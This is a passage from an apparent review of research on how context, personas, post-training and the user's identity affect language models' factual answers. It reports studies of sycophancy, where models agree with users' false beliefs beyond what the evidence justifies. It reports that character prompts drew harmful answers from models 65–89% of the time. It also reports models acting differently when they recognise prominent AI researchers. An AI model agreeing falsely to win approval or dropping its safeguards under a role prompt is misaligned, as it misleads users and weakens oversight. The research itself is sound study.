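Ravfogel and colleagues trained all the network's parameters in a version with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and 99% true texts. The network memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, and at that stage it predicted the correct second attribute in both true and false texts. A truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or nearly a million texts, of which about 10,000 were false. At about the same time, the network began to assign a lower probability to the correct attribute when the first statement was false. Raising the share of true texts to 99.9% delayed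 the truth direction but did not prevent it. When all the texts were true, this network never developed a truth direction.

The same sequence appeared with sentences in English. Ravfogel and colleagues took simple facts from a collection called CounterFact, such as which language a person speaks, and made false versions by swapping in another attribute of the same type. They joined the sentences into pairs, either both true or both false, and trained small transformers with two, five or nine layers on them. By the end of training, a probe on the last layer separated true from false almost perfectly. The researchers had built the clustering into the data, so the experiment shows that a network will exploit clustering where it exists. Each network also learned only one type of fact, whereas the truth directions in large models work across many subjects. The researchers leave explaining those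 broader directions to future work.

They also looked at saved versions of Pythia-6.9B, an open base model trained on web text, from different points in its training. They put four statements in each prompt, with either only true or only false ones before the last:

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe's score for true or false context (0.5 is guessing) | Extra uncertainty after a false context |
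|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 | 0.286 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 | 0.419 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.518 |

Here the two phases overlap, and the truth signal grows while the model is still memorising, perhaps because training keeps introducing new facts. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation produces the signal in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. They present their mechanism as one way a truth direction can arise and expect that large models may use others.

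Steady improvement on simple facts may also hide instability on harder ones. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OLMo 3, a family of open models, saved during training. They showed each version some obviously true or false claims with labels, then asked it to label common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that goes by what sounds true will get these wrong. During training, the models switched back and forth between following what is true and what sounds true, while their scores on ordinary tests stayed stable. A probe that works on plain facts about languages may therefore be partly detecting plausibility.

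### Do falsehoods cluster in real text?

The theory depends on false statements clustering in ordinary writing. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on *MAVEN-Fact* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a dataset that labels 112,276 events by whether the text presents them as having happened. They used the training portion and kept only the labels that expressed certainty, which left 71,274 event mentions in 2,913 documents. Of these, 2.09% were "certain-false". If the labels were independent, both events in a pair would be certain-false 0.044% of the time. For pairs in the same document, the rate was about twice as high, at 0.09%. The share of certain-false events also varied 23% more between documents than it would by chance, and the sample is large enough to rule out a coincidence.

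The clustering is real, but it does not support the argument, because the label marks an event that the text presents as certain not to happen or not to have happened. In one example from Li, Peng and colleagues, a driver brakes but is "unable to stop in time", and the event "stop" gets this label. The sentence reports that the driver did not stop, which may be true. Annotators judged the events from the text alone, so the labels do not record whether any article was accurate.

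Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) took the documents in *MAVEN* from the introductions of English Wikipedia articles, almost a third of which are about military conflicts. Ravfogel and colleagues incorrectly describe the documents as news articles. An article on a failed siege will naturally mention several things that did not happen, and an honest writer will make clear that they did not.

One annotation rule could even create clustering. If annotators labeled an event as certain not to have happened, they had to give the same label to any event in the document that was a precondition for it.

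Models also represent denial and falsehood differently. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares a direction that reverses when a sentence contains a negation with one that tracks truth whether or not the sentence is negated. In an early layer, the first explains about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations and the second about 10%. By the middle layers, the second explains more than the first. A model could therefore learn to predict more non-events after a non-event without using the general truth direction.

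Even at face value, the clustering is weak. One certain-false event raises the chance that another event in the same document is certain-false from 2.1% to about 4.3%, whereas in the artificial texts, one false statement makes the next almost certain to be false. At the measured rates, knowing one label provides about 0.0003 bits of information about another, compared with about 0.15 bits if all labels in a document always matched. A model can combine evidence from many sentences, but the incentive to track this pattern is still far smaller than in the experiments.

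The hypothesis is still plausible, since a conspiracy forum surely contains more false claims per page than an encyclopedia. To measure the effect, researchers would need documents in which someone had fact-checked each claim.

### What a false sentence does to the next answer

Ravfogel and colleagues tested their theory's prediction on Llama 3 8B, an open model from 2024. They gave it CounterFact sentences about which language a person speaks and measured the probability it assigned to the correct language at the end. After two false sentences of the same kind, the correct language was about 4.55 times less likely than after two true ones. Some of this gap may come from the true sentences raising the probability rather than the false ones lowering it.

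The theory predicts this result, but it has two other possible explanations. The model may have inferred that the writer was careless, or it may have continued a list that pairs names with the wrong languages. Continuing the list is enough to explain the result, because all the sentences in the test concern the same type of fact. Putting false sentences about chemistry before a question about languages would have been a better test of a general truth signal.

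There is good evidence that models continue such patterns. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave older models sorting tasks with examples that swapped the labels consistently, such as calling every sport an animal. After 40 of these examples, the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J chose the swapped label about twice as often as it had without any. It had learned the specific error, whereas a signal that only marked the examples as false would have made its mistakes more random. The researchers then disabled five attention heads, parts of the network that copied labels from earlier examples. Across 14 datasets, this removed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and incorrect examples, and barely affected performance when the examples were correct. The other 61% could have many causes, including a truth signal.

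Newer models copy errors too. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, put wrong answers to a question into the conversation before GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered it. Performance fell by 38% on mathematics and 40% on coding, and the models often repeated the wrong answer. A model could repeat an answer without inferring whether other statements are true.

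Copying is a less likely explanation when every question has a new answer, as when a model keeps a running total over many turns. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used this task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and inserted errors into the record of the models' earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the less accurately the models carried out the next step. This held even for very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 when they answered without first reasoning in writing. However, wrong sums are as much evidence of an author who is careless at arithmetic as of a false text, so the result does not favour the view that models track truth over the view that they infer an author.

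Earlier errors did not affect Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training had taught these models to solve the task instead of continuing the text, or that they worked through each turn without looking back at earlier answers. The strongest assistants of late 2026 also reason before they answer, so the results from Llama 3 8B may be a poor guide to their behaviour.

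Two other experiments suggest that the source of the false statements matters. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) took models prompted or fine-tuned to be truthful and replaced some of their correct answers with wrong ones. The models rarely lied when answering later questions. If falsehoods in the context were enough to switch a truth bit, more false answers should have followed. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024), GPT-4's truthfulness became much less consistent after ten question-and-answer pairs that scored low on truthfulness, but its average score changed little. The other models appeared unaffected.

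Ravfogel and colleagues also tried to show that Llama 3 8B uses its truth direction. A probe separated true from false CounterFact sentences with over 95% accuracy in every middle and later layer. They computed the difference between the average layer 11 activations for true and false sentences, then added three times that difference to the model's activations as it processed text. The correct answer tended to become more likely, even after false sentences, which is better evidence that the model uses the direction than the probe's accuracy alone.

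The direction in Llama came from a narrow set of facts, so it may represent only one kind of truth rather than truth in general. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that steering along directions specific to one kind of truth raised models' confidence in correct answers, while steering along a general direction slightly reduced performance.

Information about truth seems to pass from one sentence to the next along such directions. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) moved the internal representation of one sentence along a truth direction to see whether the representation of a related sentence would move along it too. They conclude that the direction is one cause of the model's judgment about the second sentence. But the outputs of their probes often also shifted after sentences that should have made no difference, so the probes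 did not measure truth alone.

### What separates this view from the persona view

In the mixture formula from the first section, the truth bit corresponds to a world with two kinds of writer, one who is always right and one who answers at random. The only evidence of which one is writing is whether the earlier statements were true. Ravfogel and colleagues describe their hypothesis as a simple way to quantify the persona hypothesis. They overstate its contrast with the account by Joshi and colleagues, which they say relies on differences in wording between true and false text. Joshi and colleagues also count agreement on facts among the features that truthful writers may share. However, the arithmetic experiment by Joshi and colleagues put a name before every equation, and the newer experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues shows that a network can track truth without such a label.

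Under this view, as under the persona view, truth is hard to distinguish from agreement, because the "correct" attribute is the one that the training text most often pairs with a subject. If a myth is more common than its correction, a model of this kind would treat the myth as true and an accurate correction as a sign that the text is unreliable.

The views lead to different predictions when the context makes no factual claims. The prompt "You are a physics expert" contains no claim about physics that a model could check against its memory. If models track only whether statements are true, neither this prompt nor bad spelling should affect their answers, but both could if models infer a kind of writer. A false statement about something the model has never memorised cannot change whether the model treats the context as true, though its tone might still suggest an unreliable writer.

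They also predict different mistakes. In Ravfogel and colleagues' network, a false context makes the next answer less certain. But when GPT-3 answered a question about aspartame in the voice of a conspiracy theorist, it named specific diseases. A truth bit could produce such answers only if the model had also stored the popular falsehood for each subject. The model would then have to select one of two stored answers, much as Joshi and colleagues believe their arithmetic network did.

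A writer can also be reliable on one subject and wrong about another, which a single true-or-false label for the whole text cannot represent. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), replaying a role-play to a model reversed how it represented facts relevant to the conversation but left its representation of general facts roughly unchanged. This result is more consistent with the model representing a character with particular beliefs than with it applying one label to everything.

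Researchers could separate the two views by varying style and truth independently. For example, they could ask models the same chemistry question after polished passages that make false claims about geography and after clumsy passages that make true ones. Models should answer better after the clumsy passages if they track truth alone, and after the polished passages if they rely mainly on style.

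## The view that training has already settled who is speaking

On both views so far, a model estimates from each new context how reliable the text is likely to be. This suits a base model, which has no fixed speaker. But in post-training, developers reinforce accurate answers from a single character, the Assistant, so when a user asks a question, the model may have little left to infer about who will answer.

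Marks and colleagues propose a version of this idea called the persona selection model, and they credit Andreas, among others, with earlier versions. On their view, a model learns to simulate a vast range of characters during pretraining, when it only predicts text, and post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant. In a shorter account, they describe the Assistant before post-training as pure role-play. Afterwards it is still a character whose lines the model predicts, but training has established that it is especially knowledgeable and helpful.

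A strict version of the idea treats each training example as evidence about the speaker. If x is the prompt and y is the reply that training reinforces, then for each kind of writer w:

new weight on w ∝ old weight on w × P(y | x, w)

Training a model on a reply shifts probability towards the writers who would have given it, just as reading a revealing prompt does. Marks and colleagues think this version of the view is somewhat too strong, but it yields clear predictions.

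### Evidence from narrow training

One prediction is that a model trained on a peculiar habit will pick up other habits of the people who have it. Betley, Cocola and colleagues tested this in 2025 with old bird names. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 obsolete names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838), according to *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026). The model took on a broad nineteenth-century persona. Marks and colleagues mention that it said the United States has 38 states.

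That was true from 1876 to 1889, but there were only 26 states when Audubon's book appeared, so the model had not just adopted the date of its source. It answered as someone from roughly that century might. It surely still had the modern number stored, and its new training data covered only birds, so the factual answer clearly went wrong because the implied speaker changed.

However, the researchers changed the speaker by retraining the model, so the result does not show that a prompt could do the same. Betley and colleagues also found a much weaker effect in open models. Clarke and colleagues ran a variant on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, and a person checked 220 answers that an automatic judge had labelled as nineteenth-century. Only 55.5% showed a coherent character, and much of the rest contained old-fashioned fragments. Some of the effect may therefore be a looser shift towards old-fashioned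 text rather than the adoption of a coherent character.

Marks and colleagues also cite models trained to write insecure code, which went on to express a desire to harm people, but not if the training prompts had explicitly requested insecure code. Their explanation is that a reply is weaker evidence about a character when someone has asked for it. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that, in five models, how often a fine-tuned model showed a persona's behaviour in the training domain predicted, with varying accuracy, how often it did so in other domains.

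*Story Imprinting* (2026) complicates this account. It fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6, an open model, on stories about human characters. In the stories, helpful characters talked about bees whenever someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters talked about crows. In ordinary chats, the Assistant then adopted the helpful characters' quirk about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' about 10%, averaged over versions with the animals swapped. The stories were not about the Assistant, and the pretraining text is unlikely to have contained a type of person who responds to prohibitions by talking about bees. The model therefore seems to have attached a new habit to a kind of character, not just selected one learned in pretraining.

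In another test using the same method, the stories differed only in the name of a character's university. GPT-4.1's Assistant adopted the quirks of characters from elite universities 49.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% for characters from other universities. This hints that training had already made the Assistant resemble an expert, but the model may be responding to social status instead.

### A direction for the Assistant

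Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant in the activations of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and ghost. For each role, they combined five role prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 answers, and used a second language model to filter out those that did not fit the role. They averaged the activations over each role's remaining answers, and did the same for the model's default voice. The Assistant Axis is the default average minus the mean of the role averages.

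This direction closely matches the main dimension along which the roles differ. The default Assistant is only 3% of the way in from one end of that dimension, compared with at least 27% on each of the next nine dimensions. Reviewers and consultants are near the Assistant's end, and bards and ghosts are near the other.

"Generalist" is among the roles most similar to the Assistant in all three models, as is "specialist" in Gemma. "Fool" is among the least similar in Gemma and Llama, so playing an expert should require a smaller change than playing a fool. But the axis measures resemblance to the Assistant, not competence, and poets are also far from the Assistant. Competence may involve several directions, because "amateur" lies near one end of the second dimension in all three models, while the Assistant is somewhere in the middle.

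Lu and colleagues found that a model given a professional role usually keeps its identity as the Assistant. A model told to be a lawyer would typically offer legal advice while still describing itself as a language model. The researchers could weaken this identity by pushing the model's activations away from the Assistant. Qwen then claimed to have been born in São Paulo when told to be an economist.

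Conversations can also move a model along the axis. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed near the Assistant's end when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. The content of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis. Requests for bounded tasks and practical instructions kept models near the Assistant's end, which suggests that ordinary factual questions would too.

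Some prompts easily overcome this pull. When Lu and colleagues prompted models to play a character likely to comply with harmful requests, the models gave harmful answers 65–89% of the time, compared with 0.5–4.5% without the character. They conclude that post-training ties models only loosely to the Assistant.

The axis seems to come largely from pretraining. Lu and colleagues took it from the post-trained versions of two models and used it to steer the corresponding base models, which then described helpful professions such as therapist and consultant more often when completing the phrase "My job is to". *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) similarly reports that directions for character traits form early in pretraining and still steer the model after post-training. However, Lu and colleagues tested no frontier models and switched off Qwen's written reasoning.

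### What this implies for accuracy

Marks and colleagues do not work out what their model implies for factual accuracy. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from their paper or any experiment.

Suppose that a competent speaker answers 70% of questions correctly and any other speaker 30%. If p is the probability that the speaker is competent, the expected accuracy is 0.3 + 0.4p. A cue that is r times as likely to accompany a competent speaker as any other multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by r. Let p start at 0.5 in a base model, and suppose that post-training has already raised it to 0.98, or odds of 49 to 1:

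| Cue | r | Base model: p | Base model: accuracy | Post-trained: p | Post-trained: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.50 | 50.0% | 0.98 | 69.2% |
| Expertise | 4 | 0.80 | 62.0% | 0.995 | 69.8% |
| Mild ignorance | 1/4 | 0.20 | 38.0% | 0.92 | 67.0% |
| Childish ignorance | 1/100 | 0.01 | 30.4% | 0.33 | 43.2% |

The expert cue raises the base model's accuracy by 12 points but the post-trained model's by only 0.6. A stronger cue would do little better, since even complete certainty that the speaker is an expert would add only 0.8. The cue of childish ignorance lowers the post-trained model's accuracy by 26 points. On this view, telling an assistant that it is an expert should barely improve its accuracy, while making it seem ignorant could greatly reduce it.

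Part of the contrast comes from the choice of numbers, because 1/100 is a much stronger cue than 4. The cue of mild ignorance is exactly as strong as the expert cue, and it lowers the post-trained model's accuracy by 2.2 points. That drop is still more than three times the gain from the expert cue, but many experiments would be too small to detect either effect.

The starting value of 0.98 matters even more. Under the strict version of the theory, each correct reply in training favours a competent speaker by 7 to 3. Ten such replies would turn even odds into about 4,800 to 1, and the childish cue would then lower p only to 0.98. Since post-training reinforces far more than ten correct replies, an ideal reasoner should ignore both cues. Ignorance cues can do harm only if training has established the Assistant character much less firmly than this, as the results with harmful characters suggest.

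Post-trained models may also give less weight to context in general. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of three open models on tasks that require adapting to information in the prompt, such as predicting how a particular person would answer a survey. Post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7, though it mostly preserved or improved performance on tests of general ability. One explanation they suggest is that post-training creates very strong priors.

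Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, produced a similar effect deliberately. As they trained models towards one side of a disagreement about cultural values, the models became worse at taking the other side on request, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer matched it. The experiment concerned values, not facts, but if assistants discount signs of ignorance in a similar way, those signs would reduce accuracy less. Treating the childish cue as 1/10 instead of 1/100 would leave p at 0.83 and accuracy at 63%.

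How the ignorance enters the prompt also matters. If a user tells the model to answer as a child would, it may give childish answers simply because it follows instructions. By the reasoning Marks and colleagues apply to insecure code, such answers would be weak evidence about the Assistant itself. Confused statements in the Assistant's own earlier replies would be a better test. A user's childlike writing is evidence about who is asking, and it need not make the Assistant less competent.

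### How much the character explains

Marks and colleagues are confident that the Assistant character is an important part of how current assistants behave, but less sure that it is a complete explanation or will remain a good one. The possibilities range from a model that runs the character like an operating system and has no goals of its own, to an alien agent that only plays the Assistant, which researchers nickname the "shoggoth" after a fictional monster. In between, a simple mechanism could switch between characters.

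They illustrate the last possibility with two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows only about those up to 2020. If developers train a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, the model could learn to portray Alice as lying, or it could switch to Bob for those questions. Bob would truly not know the answers, and nobody could predict his ignorance by studying Alice. A post-trained model could therefore have a competent default speaker and still answer some questions as someone less informed.

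Some errors have nothing to do with the character. Assistants have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, for example, and miscounted the letters in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues compare such mistakes to that of a fictional character who gives the wrong boiling point for water because the author doesn't know the right one.

Other observations are evidence against treating a post-trained model as a pure predictor of text. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a task that Claude tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. In one example, it assigned a probability of 88% to the outcome that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. Its base model typically assigned about 50% to each. Post-training therefore changed the model's predictions even for text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing.

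But a trained model does not always write as the Assistant. Without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued "Please write me a poem about cats" as if it were part of a computer file. How firmly training settles who is speaking may depend heavily on that formatting.

Marks and colleagues did not notice their theory becoming less useful in 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they list the effect of further reinforcement learning as an open question.

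### What a test on base models would show

If post-training is why expert cues do little, the same cues should work better on a base model. Researchers could test this by asking the base and post-trained versions of one model the same questions under the byline of an expert, an anonymous writer or a confused one. If the expert byline helped only the base model, that would support this view. If it helped neither, expert cues must fail for some other reason.

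There seems to be no published test of this kind, and the nearest evidence is mixed. On TruthfulQA, the harmful prompt lowered GPT-3's score more than the helpful prompt raised it. Post-training cannot explain that difference, because GPT-3 was a base model, but the helpful prompt's instruction to abstain might, as might GPT-3's limited knowledge.

In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, adding suitable web addresses barely changed an ordinary base model's average score. If training had left open who was writing, the addresses should have raised it. But each test question followed five sample questions with answers, which may already have indicated what kind of writer was answering. Putting Wikipedia's address in front did, however, make the model's text less toxic.

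Addresses may also be a poor cue for ordinary base models. In experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained without source labels could infer a text's hidden source from a short prompt, while models trained with labels could not. Ordinary base models may therefore rely more on the writing itself. A good test would vary the vocabulary, spelling and mistakes as well as the byline.

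## The view that models fit the answer to the person asking

Post-training may settle who is speaking, but it cannot settle who is asking, because that changes with every conversation. A doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a patient and to a colleague, and a model trained on both kinds of explanation could learn to do the same. The mixture formula can take the asker, u, into account in two places:

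P(answer | question, u) = Σ_w P(w | question, u) × P(answer | w, question, u)

If post-training has fixed the speaker as a competent Assistant, the person asking can no longer change what kind of writer replies, but can still change how that writer replies. A model can therefore still give one person a worse answer than another.

A model might fit its answer to the asker by imitating the way people write for different readers, by agreeing with the asker because training rewarded agreement, or by withholding information that the asker could misuse or misunderstand. These mechanisms lead to different mistakes, so a lower score for one group of users is not enough to identify the cause.

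### Imitating how people write for different readers

According to *Clarify User Expertise* (2026), novices need short, jargon-free answers that explain the basic concepts, while experts expect dense answers that start with the conclusion and omit the basics. A model that learns from text for both audiences could pick up this difference without instructions, but developers sometimes ask for it explicitly. The assistant in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) is instructed to avoid advanced jargon with novices and to be succinct with experts. But it is also instructed to give novices more detail, so the length of an answer doesn't reliably show whether a model is treating someone as a novice.

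Simplifying an answer mostly changes what it includes, not whether it is true. On a multiple-choice question about photosynthesis, a model should therefore choose the same option for a child as for a botanist. Imitating how people answer children would lower the score only if the simpler answer lost an essential qualification, or if the model predicted a less competent answerer, such as another pupil on a homework forum. Models would learn this imitation in pretraining, so base models should also fit their answers to the person asking. They should also leave out the basics when answering experts.

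Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, found that five of six assistants gave self-described experts fewer basic facts about giving up smoking than they gave novices. In April and May 2026 they tested the assistants, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3, with questions from 12 invented users, and counted how many of seven kinds of fact each answer contained, such as withdrawal symptoms and nicotine replacement. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which on average gave experts 2.74 facts and novices 4.17. GPT-5.5 gave experts slightly more than novices.

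The models most likely leave out what an expert already knows. However, the invented experts also differed from the novices in occupation and smoking history, and the automatic count may have missed facts in technical wording. Yousefi and colleagues doubt that the count missed facts for the two Claude models, because these models' answers to experts were not longer than their answers to novices. But this doesn't rule out missed facts, since denser wording would not make an answer longer.

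### Agreeing with the asker to win approval

Developers often post-train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model that predicts which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, the language model may learn to agree with whoever is asking, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

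Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training would make it worse. In an idealised version of RLHF, the probability that the trained model gives answer y to prompt x is

π_β(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y))

where π_base describes the model before this training, r is the learned reward, and β is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose that every answer that agrees with a user's false belief scores one point more than every answer that corrects it, and that β is 1. Training then multiplies the odds of agreeing by e, or about 2.7. A model that used to agree 20% of the time would now do so 40% of the time, but one that used to agree 1% of the time would only reach 2.7%.

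Seeking the asker's approval should therefore reduce accuracy most where the model was already unsure. It should also lead the model to the wrong answer that the asker probably believes. A model can infer that answer when the question concerns a popular myth, but on an obscure chemistry question it would need the asker to suggest one, because a biography that mentions little schooling does not indicate which wrong option the person would choose.

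The evidence that raters prefer agreement is weaker than this account might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far answers sided with the user in three public datasets of human preferences. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF (gathered by Anthropic from crowdworkers), 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (votes from the public) and 1.5 in Community Alignment (annotators in five countries). In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable.

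Much of this preference was also for agreeing with users who were right. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but only 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model might still learn to agree too broadly from raters who rightly reward agreement with valid claims.

Language models now do some of the rating, and their marking schemes can reward agreement by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write marking schemes for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The one for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After training on these schemes, Llama 3.2 3B agreed with users when it should not have in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% after training on schemes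 that favoured the opposite values. The researchers had chosen values that seemed likely to have this effect. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions.

Information about the user made a bigger difference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages as if from particular invented users, designed to get a model to agree, and sent them to 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 points for GPT-4o mini. A profile of a different user made little difference, so the increase depended on what the profile said.

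The matching profile may have helped the models predict what the user wanted to hear, as the approval account implies. It may also have made the user's claims seem better supported. The messages included moral claims and users' opinions of themselves as well as factual claims, so the 7 points do not measure a loss of factual accuracy.

Models' factual answers change when users say what they believe. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Wang and colleagues (2025) found that statements such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time, on average across seven model families. They traced this to late layers, where the models override facts they have learned. Some deference is reasonable, since a user's belief is evidence about the answer, but *A Rational Analysis* also reports that models move further towards the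 user's view than Bayes' rule justifies.

Imitation could also make a model agreeable, because people on a forum often share the views of whoever starts the thread. But if training for approval is the cause, models should agree more after RLHF than before it. Shapira and colleagues cite several studies in which sycophancy increased, but they note that most of this evidence is observational and does not clearly separate the effects of the reward and the training method.

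### Withholding information out of caution

An answer can be safe to give to one person but not to another. A cautious model should therefore refuse some users, leave out information or refer them to someone else, but it should not tell them anything false. Its answers should also differ between users only on sensitive subjects, not on harmless ones such as Olympic medals.

Yousefi and colleagues tested six assistants, and all of them named prescription medicines for quitting smoking less often to 16-year-olds than to adults, by 32 to 67 percentage points. GPT-5.5 named them in 22% of its answers to 16-year-olds and 88% of its answers to users aged 40 or 68. The models had the information, because they gave it to adults. When the researchers added an instruction to give every user the same core facts, including the names of these medicines, the gap shrank by 25 to 62 points.

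The omission was not necessarily a mistake. US regulators have not approved these medicines for adolescents, and the US Preventive Services Task Force considers the evidence on treating this age group insufficient. But an accuracy test that required the same facts in every answer would score the answer for teenagers lower.

How cautious a model is also depends on what it infers about the user's intentions. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* that changing a small model's internal estimate of those intentions changed how often it refused the same requests.

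### Do models represent the user?

A model can adapt to its users without representing who they are. For example, it might answer simply worded questions in simple words without estimating the user's education. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for such estimates in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from 2023, in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*.

Researchers had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write thousands of conversations in which the user had a given age, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status. They added "I think the education of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute, to the end of each conversation and fitted linear probes to the activations at that point. They fitted a second set of probes to the activations at the end of the user's last message, and used the directions from these probes to steer the model.

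To test the steering, the researchers asked 30 questions for each user attribute. The answers might reasonably depend on that attribute, as with how to style one's hair for a formal event. They steered the model towards contrasting users, such as one with a college education and one with only some schooling, and asked GPT-4 to match each answer to a user. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Attribute | Accuracy of the reading probe | Share of steered answers matched to the right user |
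|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Education | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Some of the changes affected content as well as tone. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered its representation of the user towards low socioeconomic status, it falsely stated that there were no direct flights. This is a single example, and the questions were not a test of accuracy.

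Chen and colleagues also let 19 people talk to the model while a dashboard showed its apparent estimates of them. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. One participant noticed that changing the education or status setting made an answer much shorter. Most of the participants were students or researchers, so the study provides little evidence about how the model treats people with less education.

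The high probe accuracies are weaker evidence that the model represents the user than they seem. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier on short fragments of text from the same conversations, without using the model's activations. It reached accuracies of 0.92 to 0.98, and all four reading probes fell within its margin of error. The role-players had written the conversations to reveal the attribute, so the text alone contained enough information to identify it. Garg concludes that the accuracies "can neither establish nor rule out" a representation of the user. Chen and colleagues had argued that the probes detected more than clues in the raw text because they did better in deeper layers, but those layers might only make the same clues easier for a linear probe to use.

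Garg did not test whether the model uses the information, so the objection does not affect the steering results. But those results have another weakness, because a direction taken from conversations with less educated users may push the model directly towards plain language without changing any estimate of who is asking. The Hawaii answer is harder to explain this way.

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) object that the users in those conversations mostly revealed themselves through stereotypes. They separated stereotypes from explicit statements of identity in tests on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They trained probes only on opening messages in which users either stated their age, gender, race or status or didn't mention it, then applied the probes to scripted conversations about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits.

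The probe on Gemma classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations after six rounds of topics stereotypically associated with Asians, such as miso soup, and in 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. Stereotypes sometimes outweighed what users had said about themselves. When the two conflicted, the probe on Llama gave the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases. Yet when users who had not stated their identity asked directly what it was, the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of answers.

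This design partly answers Garg's objection. A classifier trained only on the opening messages would find few of the same words in a conversation about soup, although the models' own replies might contain some. The study did not cover education or measure the accuracy of factual answers.

Holmov and colleagues provide better evidence that models' estimates of the user have effects. They asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions about the users in real conversations, and learned a compact representation of the models' guesses. Steering Llama 3.1 8B with this representation changed 78% of its answers about the user, compared with 13% for steering in a random direction.

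They also found that probes trained on explicit statements about the user did not transfer to ordinary conversations. On Llama, these probes scored 0.99 on further explicit statements but only 0.43 on real conversations, where 1 is perfect. Part of the gap may arise because the first test scored the probes against the stated attribute and the second against the model's own guess. Even so, experiments that place a biography before a question may not show how models treat people who reveal the same traits only through their writing.

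Frontier models also react to the user's identity, at least when they recognise the name. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 users' names and email addresses and asked it to estimate its chances of solving hard problems. Its estimates were 1.5 percentage points lower for well-known AI researchers than for ordinary members of the public. Of 24 models from six families, 22 expressed less confidence in predictions of their own behaviour when the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character. The models in the main experiment mentioned the user's identity in less than 1% of their reasoning. Zhong and colleagues measured confidence rather than accuracy, but their results show that a user's identity can affect answers to unrelated questions.

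### Expertise in real conversations

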